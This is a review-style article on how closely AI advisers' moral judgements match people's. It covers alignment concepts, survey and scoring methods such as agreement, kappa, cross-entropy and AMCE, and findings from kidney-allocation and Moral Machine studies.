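# Moral agreement between AI advisers and the people they advise, and its effect on human decisions

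## What it means for an AI adviser's moral judgements to match ours

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends an option while a person keeps the final decision. People sometimes ask such systems moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how much a grown child owes an ailing parent. The answer then carries a moral judgement, which may differ from the one the person would have reached alone. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. In a poll of 2,000 British adults released in October 2026, 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. The share of this use that involves moral questions is harder to measure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classes roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations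 with the company's Claude models as requests for guidance, and ethics was one of five smaller topics that together made up about a quarter of those requests.

A hospital has one kidney and two patients who could receive it, one aged 32 and the other 55. An AI adviser recommends the 32-year-old. The case is simplified, but doctors do face choices like it. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. after a donor died in a car crash. The surgeon had a few minutes to pick the recipient and no time to read the patients' charts. Even if this surgeon would also have picked the younger patient, whether the surgeon's judgement matches the adviser's depends on what one compares.

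### What can match

The simplest comparison is whether the adviser and the person judge the same option right. This kind of agreement is usually called decision alignment, meaning that the adviser recommends the option that the person would favour or the one that fits the person's values. These can be different options. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a standard questionnaire about their values, and counted advice as decision-aligned if it recommended the option that went with the person's higher-scoring value. If someone who puts benevolence above achievement has to choose between a friend's birthday and preparing for a work presentation, the aligned advice is to go to the birthday, even if that person would in fact have stayed home to prepare.

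Reasons are a separate matter. The adviser may favour the 32-year-old because a younger recipient stands to gain more years of life, and the surgeon because the 55-year-old drank heavily before falling ill. Swap the drinking habits and the two will disagree. Reason alignment means that the adviser justifies its recommendation by values the person holds, and agreement on verdicts is poor evidence of it: *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026)

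 reports that the strongest models agreed closely with human majority labels while the grounds they gave differed systematically from people's. The steps towards a verdict can differ as well. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Some ranked the patients' features, some dropped most features to keep the choice manageable, and some awarded points. Half used thresholds or something similar, so that age, say, might count for nothing between 30 and 40 and for a great deal past 70. An adviser that deducts a fixed amount for every year of age will often agree with such a person, but it is doing something else.

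A single case also cannot show an adviser's priorities. Choosing a 32-year-old patient over a 55-year-old shows that the adviser favours younger patients, but not how much weight it gives age relative to other features. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, therefore used 14 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. Nine pairs differed in only one feature, and five set features against each other. Two advisers that both favour younger patients can still disagree about whether to choose a 55-year-old with two children or a 32-year-old with none. The models disagreed with people mostly in trade-offs like this.

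An adviser can make the same judgement as a person without being equally unsure of it. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, six were unsure of some of their judgements and four changed their opinions during the interview. If a surgeon only narrowly favours the younger of two patients, an adviser that chooses the same patient without reservation has not reproduced the surgeon's doubt. Counting answers will not reveal that doubt, because a group that splits 60 to 40 may consist of people who are each certain or of people who are each torn. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask people how confident they are or let them avoid choosing, for example by flipping a coin.

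### Whose judgements are the standard

For an adviser with one client, the obvious standard is that client. It respects the fact that the decision is theirs, but it leaves open which version of the client counts, the surgeon at 3 a.m. or the same surgeon rested and with the charts read. Other people also have a stake. Two surgeons with opposite views about drinkers would get opposite recommendations about the same two patients, and the kidney would go to whichever patient the surgeon on call happened to favour. (Human discretion already has this effect. A perfectly personalised adviser would leave it in place.)

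Taking the majority as the standard removes that dependence but disadvantages everyone outside the majority. In the human data that Dickerson and colleagues used, about 17% of answers went against the majority choice. An adviser that always gave the majority verdict would contradict those answers, and the people it advised would not learn from it that anyone disagreed.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model should instead represent the spread of plausible judgements in a population, including disagreement and indecision, because choices like this one often have no single correct answer. The usual term is distributional match, meaning that the model chooses each option in the same proportion as people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) applies the idea by putting each dilemma to a model as many times as there are human judgements of it, then comparing the share of the model's answers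 that call the action acceptable with the share of people's.

An adviser that matches the distribution of people's moral judgements can agree with them less often than one that always gives the majority view. If 70% of people favour the younger patient, an adviser that always recommends that patient agrees with 70% of those who ask. One that recommends the younger patient at random 70% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen person only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the recommendation each person gets depends on chance. Distributional match suits a model that stands in for a population in a survey, but an adviser could reflect the same spread of views more usefully by describing it to the person who has to choose.

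An adviser could also be built to match the judgements of experts, who do not agree with the public. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that most kidney exchanges go by medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list, while many people in their surveys also wanted transplant centres to consider dependents, violent crime and misbehaviour that caused the disease. An adviser built to match hospital practice would ignore the two children at home. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg grant that experts sometimes judge better, but point out that public concerns can be valid too and that the public pays for public hospitals.

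Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose asking what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. This draws on the ideal observer tradition in moral philosophy, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if such observers would disapprove of it. They borrow an example from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans knew too little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. An adviser that met this standard might disagree with everyone it advises. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that it would still not be imposing foreign values, because people already criticise one another's judgements for ignorance and bias.

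That reply is reasonable, but the standard depends on predicting what the surgeon would think under ideal conditions. Nobody can observe this, so a wrong prediction would be hard to catch. Informed and impartial people might also disagree with each other. Two of them could know every fact about both patients and still differ over whether past drinking should count.

### Why agreement does not show that a verdict is right

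All of these standards except the idealised one measure what some group of people thinks, and a group can be wrong. Agreement between a model and the public is also weaker evidence that their shared view is right than agreement between two strangers, because developers train language models on human writing, and a model may have learned the public's mistakes from it.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally distinguish two problems. The moral value problem is to predict the distribution P(j | q, π) of judgements j that a population π would give on a question q. The moral norm problem is to produce a judgement and a justification that follows validly from the principles of some moral theory T, applied to the relevant features of the case. A model can solve either problem without solving the other, since it can predict a population's answers without a valid argument for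 any of them, or argue validly from a theory that the population rejects.

Even a valid derivation does not settle which verdict is right, because the theories conflict. The standard illustration is the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a later version, the only way to save the five is to push a bystander off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians choose the best total outcome, so they favour one death over five in both versions. Deontologists judge by duties and prohibitions, such as the one against killing one person to save others, and they reject the push. Many of them allow the diversion, and some think duties can be overridden. W. D. Ross, for example, listed seven duties and held that a weightier one could override any of them.

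The same division appears in the kidney case. A utilitarian adviser would probably choose the 32-year-old, who has more years to gain. Someone who thinks both patients have an equal claim might want to toss a coin and would be quite sure of that answer, so a researcher would be wrong to count it as indecision.

### Moral misalignment, factual error and lack of ability

An AI adviser is morally misaligned if its moral verdicts or priorities differ systematically from those of the people it advises, whoever is right. One odd answer is not enough to show a difference in values. Whether an adviser is misaligned also depends on which people it is compared with. For example, an adviser that gives no weight to whether a patient has dependents follows the practice of most kidney exchanges but disagrees with many of the people in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys.

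Some disagreements that look moral are about facts. If the adviser passes over the 55-year-old because the patient's blood type was recorded incorrectly, correcting the record should resolve the disagreement. If the disagreement remains once both sides accept the same facts, a difference in values becomes a more likely explanation.

Lack of ability is harder to separate out. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) divides moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending something that fits the weighing. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) includes another that advisers plainly need, noticing that information is missing. An adviser that chooses the 32-year-old without asking whether the kidney is compatible has failed, whatever its values.

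Zhu and Lazar think that earlier tests understated what models can do. They used a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. On a sample of 100 cases, the open-ended answers of three frontier models scored 68 to 72% against those lists. When asked to write such lists themselves, the same models captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' content. So a model that leaves a consideration out of its answer may well have been able to name it.

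The result is less informative about how well models weigh moral considerations. Small models did nearly as well at writing lists (81 to 86%), and one of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, beat the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although LLaMA's open-ended answers scored only 53.5%. A test that barely separates weak models from strong ones probably measures familiarity with moral considerations more than skill in using them. Weighing is also where inability is hardest to distinguish from different values. An adviser that gives dependents too little weight, in the surgeon's view, might be reasoning badly or have other priorities.

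Consistency can help distinguish an adviser with different values from one that is making errors. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Such shifts are a defect whatever one's values, but an adviser that ranks dependents low in every case, however the question is worded, seems much more likely to have a different priority. The test is imperfect because a system can also make the same mistake consistently.

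Good verdicts do not prove that an AI adviser is morally competent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The practical worry is that a model that performs well in tests may not do so in cases nobody has tested. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. They gave organ allocation as an example of where people would want that proof first.

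### Advising and deciding

The surgeon still makes the choice, so a mismatch between the adviser's values and the surgeon's affects the patient only through what the surgeon does with the recommendation. Hospitals also use computer systems that match donors to patients, and if such a system makes the allocation itself, any mismatch in values directly affects the outcome. A second opinion that differs from the surgeon's can be useful because it may bring up something the surgeon had overlooked, but this doesn't justify a system acting in the surgeon's name on values the surgeon rejects.

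People seem more willing to consult an AI than to let it act for them. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted caution and significant human oversight. Park and colleagues asked participants to imagine new everyday tasks and pick an AI adviser to consult, to draft a message for review, or to act on their behalf. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for acting. The tasks were hypothetical and the advisers had been tailored to each participant's values, so these figures show stated willingness under favourable conditions.

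In practice, the distinction between advising and deciding can blur. A half-asleep surgeon who accepts every recommendation has delegated the decision, whatever the hospital's rules call the system. Chat records cannot show how often people treat advice this way, because Anthropic could see what people asked Claude and what it answered, but not whether the answer changed anyone's mind.

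## How the match is measured

Researchers compare an AI adviser's moral judgements with people's by asking both the same questions separately and calculating how far their answers differ. The result depends on whom they ask, how they word the questions and which score they use.

### From a survey to a comparison

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues ran one of the kidney surveys that later studies of AI models reused. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked which features of a patient should affect priority for a kidney. People most often mentioned age, behaviour such as drinking, and general health. General health had 44 mentions. The next feature, having dependents, had 18, and the researchers dropped it.

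Asking people which features matter is better than guessing, but the cut-off excluded dependents. When Dickerson and colleagues later compared models with people on a different set of patients, dependents were the feature on which the models differed from the human majority. A survey limited to age, drinking and general health could not have revealed this difference.

Freedman and colleagues then gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people picked a recipient in all 28 pairs. The researchers shuffled the pairs and, for half of the participants, swapped the patients' positions on the screen, so that a habit of clicking on the upper patient would not be mistaken for a moral preference.

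Researchers ask a model the same questions many times because its answers are partly random and a single one may not be typical. Dickerson and colleagues gave each model their 14 pairs in the order people had seen them, kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and ran the series 60 times.

Some critics say it is unfair to compare 60 answers from one model with answers from many different people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that when many users consult a single model, they get its repeated answers. That justifies the comparison, but 60 runs are still not 60 independent opinions. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how the model answers one particular wording, but they don't show how it would answer a different one.

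### The main designs

The simplest design is a vignette, a short written case on which the respondent gives one verdict. In one example from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer changed one detail at a time, for instance by making the hostages the respondent's family, to find out which details affect the verdict. They compared 22 models with 132 people. Models that agreed with people on the original case did not necessarily shift in the same way as people when a detail changed, so agreement on one vignette is weak evidence of agreement on similar ones.

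Paired choices let researchers vary many details at once. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions collected there from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups would die. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: men and women, young and old, fit and less fit, high and low status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

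Because the details were randomised, researchers could isolate the effect of each one by averaging over the rest. The result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the difference an attribute makes to the probability that respondents spare a group. It runs from −1 to 1, and *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains that 0 means no systematic effect. The Moral Machine's value for age was 0.49, so respondents spared the young about 75% of the time when young and old characters were in opposite groups. Nine such numbers form a preference profile. Researchers can also calculate a profile for a model, as Takemoto (2023) did in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* by turning the pictures into text.

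Freedman and colleagues summarised their paired choices differently, with one score for each type of patient. In the Bradley–Terry model, which they used, the probability that respondents choose patient i over patient j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236. The predicted share for the healthy patient is therefore 1 / 1.236, or 81%.

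Value questionnaires measure priorities more directly. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how much considerations such as harm, fairness and loyalty matter to them. The Defining Issues Test includes dilemmas, but its score depends on which considerations respondents rank as important. Both are quick, and researchers have years of human data from them. But two people who give fairness the same high rating may still disagree about who should get a donated kidney.

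Other researchers use real dilemmas that a crowd has already judged. Many come from "Am I the Asshole", a forum on Reddit where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. These cases are closest to what people bring to an AI adviser, but the poster gives only one side, and the voters are not a representative sample. They are also less common in research than invented cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 37 used artificial dilemmas, 24 used staged everyday scenarios, 14 used cases from real sources and 7 used established psychological questionnaires.

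### The scores

Suppose 70% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients and 30% would give it to the older, while a model picks the younger patient 99% of the time. Whether this counts as a good match depends almost entirely on which scoring method is used.

Agreement with the majority label is the share of the model's answers that match the option most people chose:

agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[mᵢ = hᵢ],

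where mᵢ is the model's answer to question i, hᵢ is the majority's, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model scores 0.99, which is nearly perfect. A model that reproduced the human split would score only 0.70. The majority labels can also contradict each other. If three people rank three patients ABC, BCA and CAB, most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A model in full agreement with these labels would be going round in a circle that none of the three people is in.

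Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if the model and the people answered independently, each at their usual rates. If people call the action acceptable in 90 of 100 cases and a model calls it acceptable every time, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa is 0. This is a useful correction. But kappa also depends on the mix of cases. A model that agrees with people 90% of the time and uses each label as often as they do gets a kappa of 0.80 if the labels are evenly split and 0.44 if nine in ten are the same. On a single question like the kidney example, where the majority label never varies, kappa is 0 however often the model agrees.

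Mean absolute error compares shares instead of labels:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of people who choose a given option in question i and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that do. Here it is |0.99 − 0.70| = 0.29. Cross-entropy measures how poorly the model's shares predict people's answers, with a heavy penalty for options the model almost never picks:

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ,

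where k runs over the options. For the decisive model this is −(0.7 ln 0.99 + 0.3 ln 0.01), about 1.39. For a model that reproduces the split it is 0.61. Adding two more models to the example shows where the scores disagree.

| How the model splits (younger/older) | Agreement with the majority | Error in shares | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 70/30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 |
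| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 41/59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

A model that chooses by coin toss scores better than the decisive one on both distribution scores, although its advice would be useless. The error in shares is also the same for a model that exaggerates the majority view (99/1 in the table) and one that usually picks the patient the majority didn't choose (41/59).

Cross-entropy has two further problems. First, its best possible value depends on how divided people are, so 0.61 is perfect for a 70/30 split but poor for a 95/5 split, where a perfect match scores 0.20. Subtracting the best possible value fixes this. Second, the score becomes infinite if the model never picks an option that some people chose. A model that picks the older patient 1% of the time has a 55% chance of never doing so in 60 runs. Researchers then have to replace the zero with a small number, and their choice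 strongly affects the score. For the 70/30 split, using 0.01 gives a score of 1.39, and using 0.001 gives 2.07.

Sorting shares into broad classes avoids infinite scores but loses detail. Sauter and Schirmer put shares above 60% into one class, shares below 40% into another, and the rest into an ambiguous middle class. On that measure, shares of 70% and 99% count as full agreement.

For preference profiles, the usual score is Euclidean distance. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, applied it to 75 model configurations:

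D = √ Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²,

where mₖ and hₖ are the model's and people's AMCE values for each of the nine factors. The distance does not show where the difference lies. A model that differs from people by 0.3 on age alone is exactly as far away as one that differs by 0.1 on all nine factors. It also gives every factor equal weight, so a gap on swerving counts as much as an equal gap on saving more lives.

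### What can distort the result

Human disagreement limits how well any model can do. In the kidney data where 17% of answers went against the majority, no fixed set of verdicts could match more than 83% of individual answers. On another set of kidney choices by 132 people, Dickerson and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a simple statistical model, to 30 answers from each person, which correctly predicted 77.6% of the rest. By that benchmark, a language model that reached 75% on those data would be doing about as well as one could expect, but 75% would be poor on cases where nearly everyone agrees. Chance also affects the measured match, because in a sample of 100 people from a population that splits 70/30, the share on each side will often differ from the population's by four or five points.

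People also sometimes answer the same moral question differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two small studies, of 30 and 82 people, that asked participants the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks and varied only the order. Participants almost never changed their choice on uncontroversial pairs. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice roughly 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Most surveys ask each question once, so they cannot distinguish a person who firmly favours the older patient from one who happened to pick that patient on the day.

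The wording and order of questions affect both people's and models' answers. When Dickerson and colleagues described the second patient first, one model changed its choice in 5 of 14 pairs and another in none. Removing the earlier questions from the conversation led two models that had put drinking habits ahead of age to put age first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote Reddit dilemmas and collected 129,156 judgements from four models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial edits but flipped when the story was told in another person's voice. This is a particular concern for advice because people seeking it usually tell the story from their own point of view.

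Because order and wording can change a model's answers, researchers usually average over several versions of each question. Sauter and Schirmer used three forms of each question, two orders and ten repetitions, for 60 answers per scenario. Averaging can mislead, because a model that always picks one option in one order and the other option in the reverse order will look evenly split. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that order and wording shift human judgements too, so tests of people need the same precautions. People and models also need to be asked the same question. Moral Machine visitors looked at pictures and decided what the car should do, while Takemoto's 2023 study asked models in text which case was "better for autonomous driving".

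A question can also leave out the answer people want to give. In the Moral Machine, nobody could say that the car should ignore a person's sex or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran a simplified version with and without that option. Forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of participants saved women, but 97.9% preferred equal treatment when they could choose it. In a reply, the Moral Machine team objected that the options favoring one group mentioned killing, while the equal-treatment option did not. They also reported that when 585,531 visitors adjusted sliders on which the midpoint meant equal treatment, the strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained, but the preference for high-status characters did not. The forced choice probably exaggerated some preferences, and Bigman and Gray's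 wording probably exaggerated the wish for equality.

Refusals are easy to overlook. Takemoto's 2023 study discarded answers that did not clearly pick a case. Two OpenAI models gave valid answers about 95% of the time, and one version of Llama 2 did so about 80% of the time. The study left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never gave a valid answer. Discarding answers can change the result substantially. If a model answers 80% of the questions and picks the younger patient in 70% of those answers, it could favor the younger patient in anywhere from 56% to 76% of all questions, depending on what it would have picked in the rest. An adviser's refusal to choose may also be the most important thing to record.

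Models may have seen the test cases during training. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 66 of 69 papers used fixed sets of cases, many of them public. Randomly generated dilemmas prevent a model from memorising individual answers, but it could still have learned from news coverage of the Moral Machine that people prefer to spare the young. New, unpublished cases are a better safeguard.

The human sample may not represent the people who will use the adviser. Delphi, an early system for predicting moral judgements, learned from 1.75 million of them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most came from educated crowd workers in the United States. The Moral Machine reached far more countries, but its visitors chose to take part. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia,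 so a model that matched those countries perfectly would look misaligned when compared with the world average.

### Cases that hand over the relevant facts

Someone asking how much they owe an ailing father might write three paragraphs about work, a brother who lives nearby, the drive and last Christmas, and mention in passing that their father has begged to stay in his own home. A good adviser has to notice that this plea matters. In a typical test case, the researcher has already picked out the important facts and deleted everything else. Snoswell and colleagues found this in 68 of the 69 papers and compare it to doing 99% of the work for the model. Their criticism is fair, though the 99% figure is rhetorical.

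Kilov and colleagues tested whether irrelevant facts in a scenario affect how well models perform compared with people. They first had 590 people compare written answers to 12 published vignettes from six models and from members of the public, without knowing which was which. Every model matched or beat the human answers on all five abilities tested, even though the researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers for each case. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts.

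The new cases in this experiment were both noisier and unpublished, so some of the drop could come from models having seen the old vignettes in training. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that succeeds on tidy cases will handle a long, rambling message.

Researchers defend simple cases because they allow control. If a model and a person disagree about a patient described by only three features, the disagreement is very unlikely to come from one of them overlooking a fact. Dickerson and colleagues defend their kidney cases this way, saying they are meant to isolate value judgements rather than test hospital policy. Awad and colleagues likewise made every death certain, which they admit is unrealistic, because the study would otherwise have become unmanageable. Even Kilov and colleagues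 grant that prepared cases help with standardisation.

Dilemmas that state the facts clearly are better for testing whether a model's priorities differ from people's, and messy ones are better for testing whether the model finds the facts. Researchers could help separate the two by giving a model the same dilemma twice, once in a short version and once buried in a long message. If the verdict changes, the model probably missed something in the long message.

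### What a sound report contains

A percentage of agreement means little without the details behind it. A reader needs to know:

- who the human respondents were, how many judged each case, and how the researchers recruited them
- the exact questions and options, including whether respondents could decline to choose, and any differences between the human and model versions
- the model's version, the date and settings, the number of runs, and whether earlier questions stayed in the conversation
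- how often the model refused or gave an unclear answer, and what the researchers did with those cases
- the human and model shares for every case, so that others can calculate a different score
- at least one score for majority agreement and one for the distribution, next to the best result that human disagreement allows
- how much the answers changed with order, wording and repetition, for people as well as for the model
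- whether the cases, or the human answers to them, were public before the model's training ended

Only 28 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed checked whether a model gave consistent judgements across similar cases or repeated questions.

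## Where models agree with people and where they differ

Language models usually agree with people about moral choices that nearly everyone would make the same way, and differ from them more where people are divided. The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues shows this well because people and models chose between the same patients.

### Which patient comes first

The researchers tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the 14 paired choices 60 times. When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did.

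The models and people agreed less about dependents. Most people favoured the patient who had more. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models did too when the patients were otherwise identical, but they disagreed with people when the patients also differed in age or drinking. One pair was an 18-year-old with no dependents and a 32-year-old with two, neither of whom drank. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old in 97% of runs.

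Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to prefer patients with fewer dependents, and Dickerson and colleagues call it completely misaligned with people on this point. But in all three pairs that differed only in dependents, the patient with fewer dependents was described first. When the researchers swapped the order of the descriptions, the model changed five choices, all in pairs where the number of dependents differed. At least part of its apparent preference was probably a tendency to pick the patient described first.

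Dickerson and colleagues tested how models rank the features against each other by having each model judge all 28 pairs of the eight patient types from Freedman and colleagues' survey, 30 times per pair. Every model agreed with the 289 human respondents about the top two types and the bottom two. For the four types in the middle, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse.

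Several models based their choices on a single feature. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the patients' health or drinking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. This is close to a lexicographic ordering, in which a second feature matters only when the options tie on the first. People were more flexible, and might still choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. In two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the dominant feature switched from drinking to age when the earlier questions were left out, so a rigid ranking in one test does not prove that a model has a stable priority.

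The contrast between easy and hard cases is clearest in pairs of transplant patients designed by Boerstler and colleagues. In the easy pairs, typically more than 90% of people chose the same patient, and the models chose that patient too. In several of the divisive pairs, most models chose the patient whom most people had not. People sometimes gave a patient's children or drinking habits more weight than a difference in serious crimes, while models often did not. Models also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient stood to gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less weight to waiting time and obesity.

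If people split 55 to 45 on a question, an adviser that takes the less popular side contradicts only slightly more of them than one that takes the other, so going against a slim majority is at most a minor failing in itself. The bigger concern is that most models favor the same side, so their advice could push people toward that side on a question that divides them.

### How much doubt models express

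Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the human majority. Dickerson and colleagues report figures of 0.2% to 6.2% for eight of the models, but these count how often each model departed from its own usual choice, as most of the answer tables in the paper's appendix confirm. The low figures therefore show that each model answered consistently, not that it agreed with people. A model could score 0% while disagreeing with the human majority on every pair.

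The comparison is uneven even as a measure of decisiveness, because a split among many people is weak evidence of how unsure each of them is. A further experiment gives better evidence because it added the option of flipping a coin. People used the coin at fairly similar rates across the pairs, while models hardly ever used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still far less than people did.

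Models rarely chose the option to express indecision, and its wording was not the main reason. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash responded somewhat to the change, but indecision stayed rare. A surgeon torn between two patients would therefore probably get a firm recommendation from any of these models, even if the model had an option to express uncertainty.

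The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used the choices of the 132 people they had fitted the decision tree to. They trained the models on the same 30 choices from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining 10.

| Model | Correct predictions, two options (before → after) | Correct predictions, coin allowed (before → after) |
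|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% → 69.3% | 40.9% → 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% → 73.6% | 45.9% → 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% → 76.7% | 45.2% → 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% → 72.1% | 41.4% → 56.4% |

The best of the four came within about a percentage point of simple statistical models fitted to the same data, so it had learned most of what anyone has extracted from that data. After training, the models' choices on drinking and dependents looked much more like people's. They also began to use the coin, which none had done before.

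The trained models did not learn when a person would hesitate and flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues see this as a failure to learn the finer points of human judgement.

That may be too harsh, because the models saw a description of the two patients and nothing about the person choosing. If people flipped the coin in a fifth of all cases, whoever the patients were, a model that flipped at random at the same rate would still miss 80% of people's coin flips, and 80% of its own flips would fall on cases where the person had chosen a patient. People's indecision was spread fairly evenly over the 14 pairs, so much of the mismatch may be unavoidable for a model that knows nothing about the individual. Even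 when Dickerson and colleagues put a few of a person's own choices into the prompt, the models did not recover that person's preferences.

### Larger models and more capable models

If models disagreed with people only because they were weak, the disagreement should shrink as models grow. In January 2026 Takemoto tested this on 75 model configurations from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude families, nearly all released in 2024 and 2025. The smallest had 0.27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the largest had about 1,000 billion. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 self-driving-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine type. Takemoto then measured the distance D between the model's nine preferences and those of the people who had used the website, and found that it falls with size S roughly as

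D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as large. The largest models differed less from one another than the smallest did.

The direction of the trend matters more than the exact curve. In the fitted model, size accounts for half of the variation (R² = 0.50), and a logarithmic curve fits almost as well (0.47). Takemoto had to use published estimates of size for the closed models. Larger models also tend to have more training data and funding, and comparing existing models cannot fully separate the influence of these factors from that of size.

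Models that write out intermediate steps before answering were closer to people than others of the same size, especially among small models. In Takemoto's fitted equation, this reasoning changes log₁₀ D by −0.156 + 0.057 log₁₀ S, where D is the distance from people and S is the number of parameters in billions. The distance is therefore about 30% smaller at 1 billion parameters, 9% smaller at 100 billion, and no smaller at roughly 550 billion.

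*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, November 2025) appears to point the other way. Kirgis tested 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3. The questions were based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop. It traces moral judgements to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each model read 116 one-sentence descriptions of bad or odd behaviour and rated how wrong each was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and in another, a girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those from a nationally representative US sample, published in 2015.

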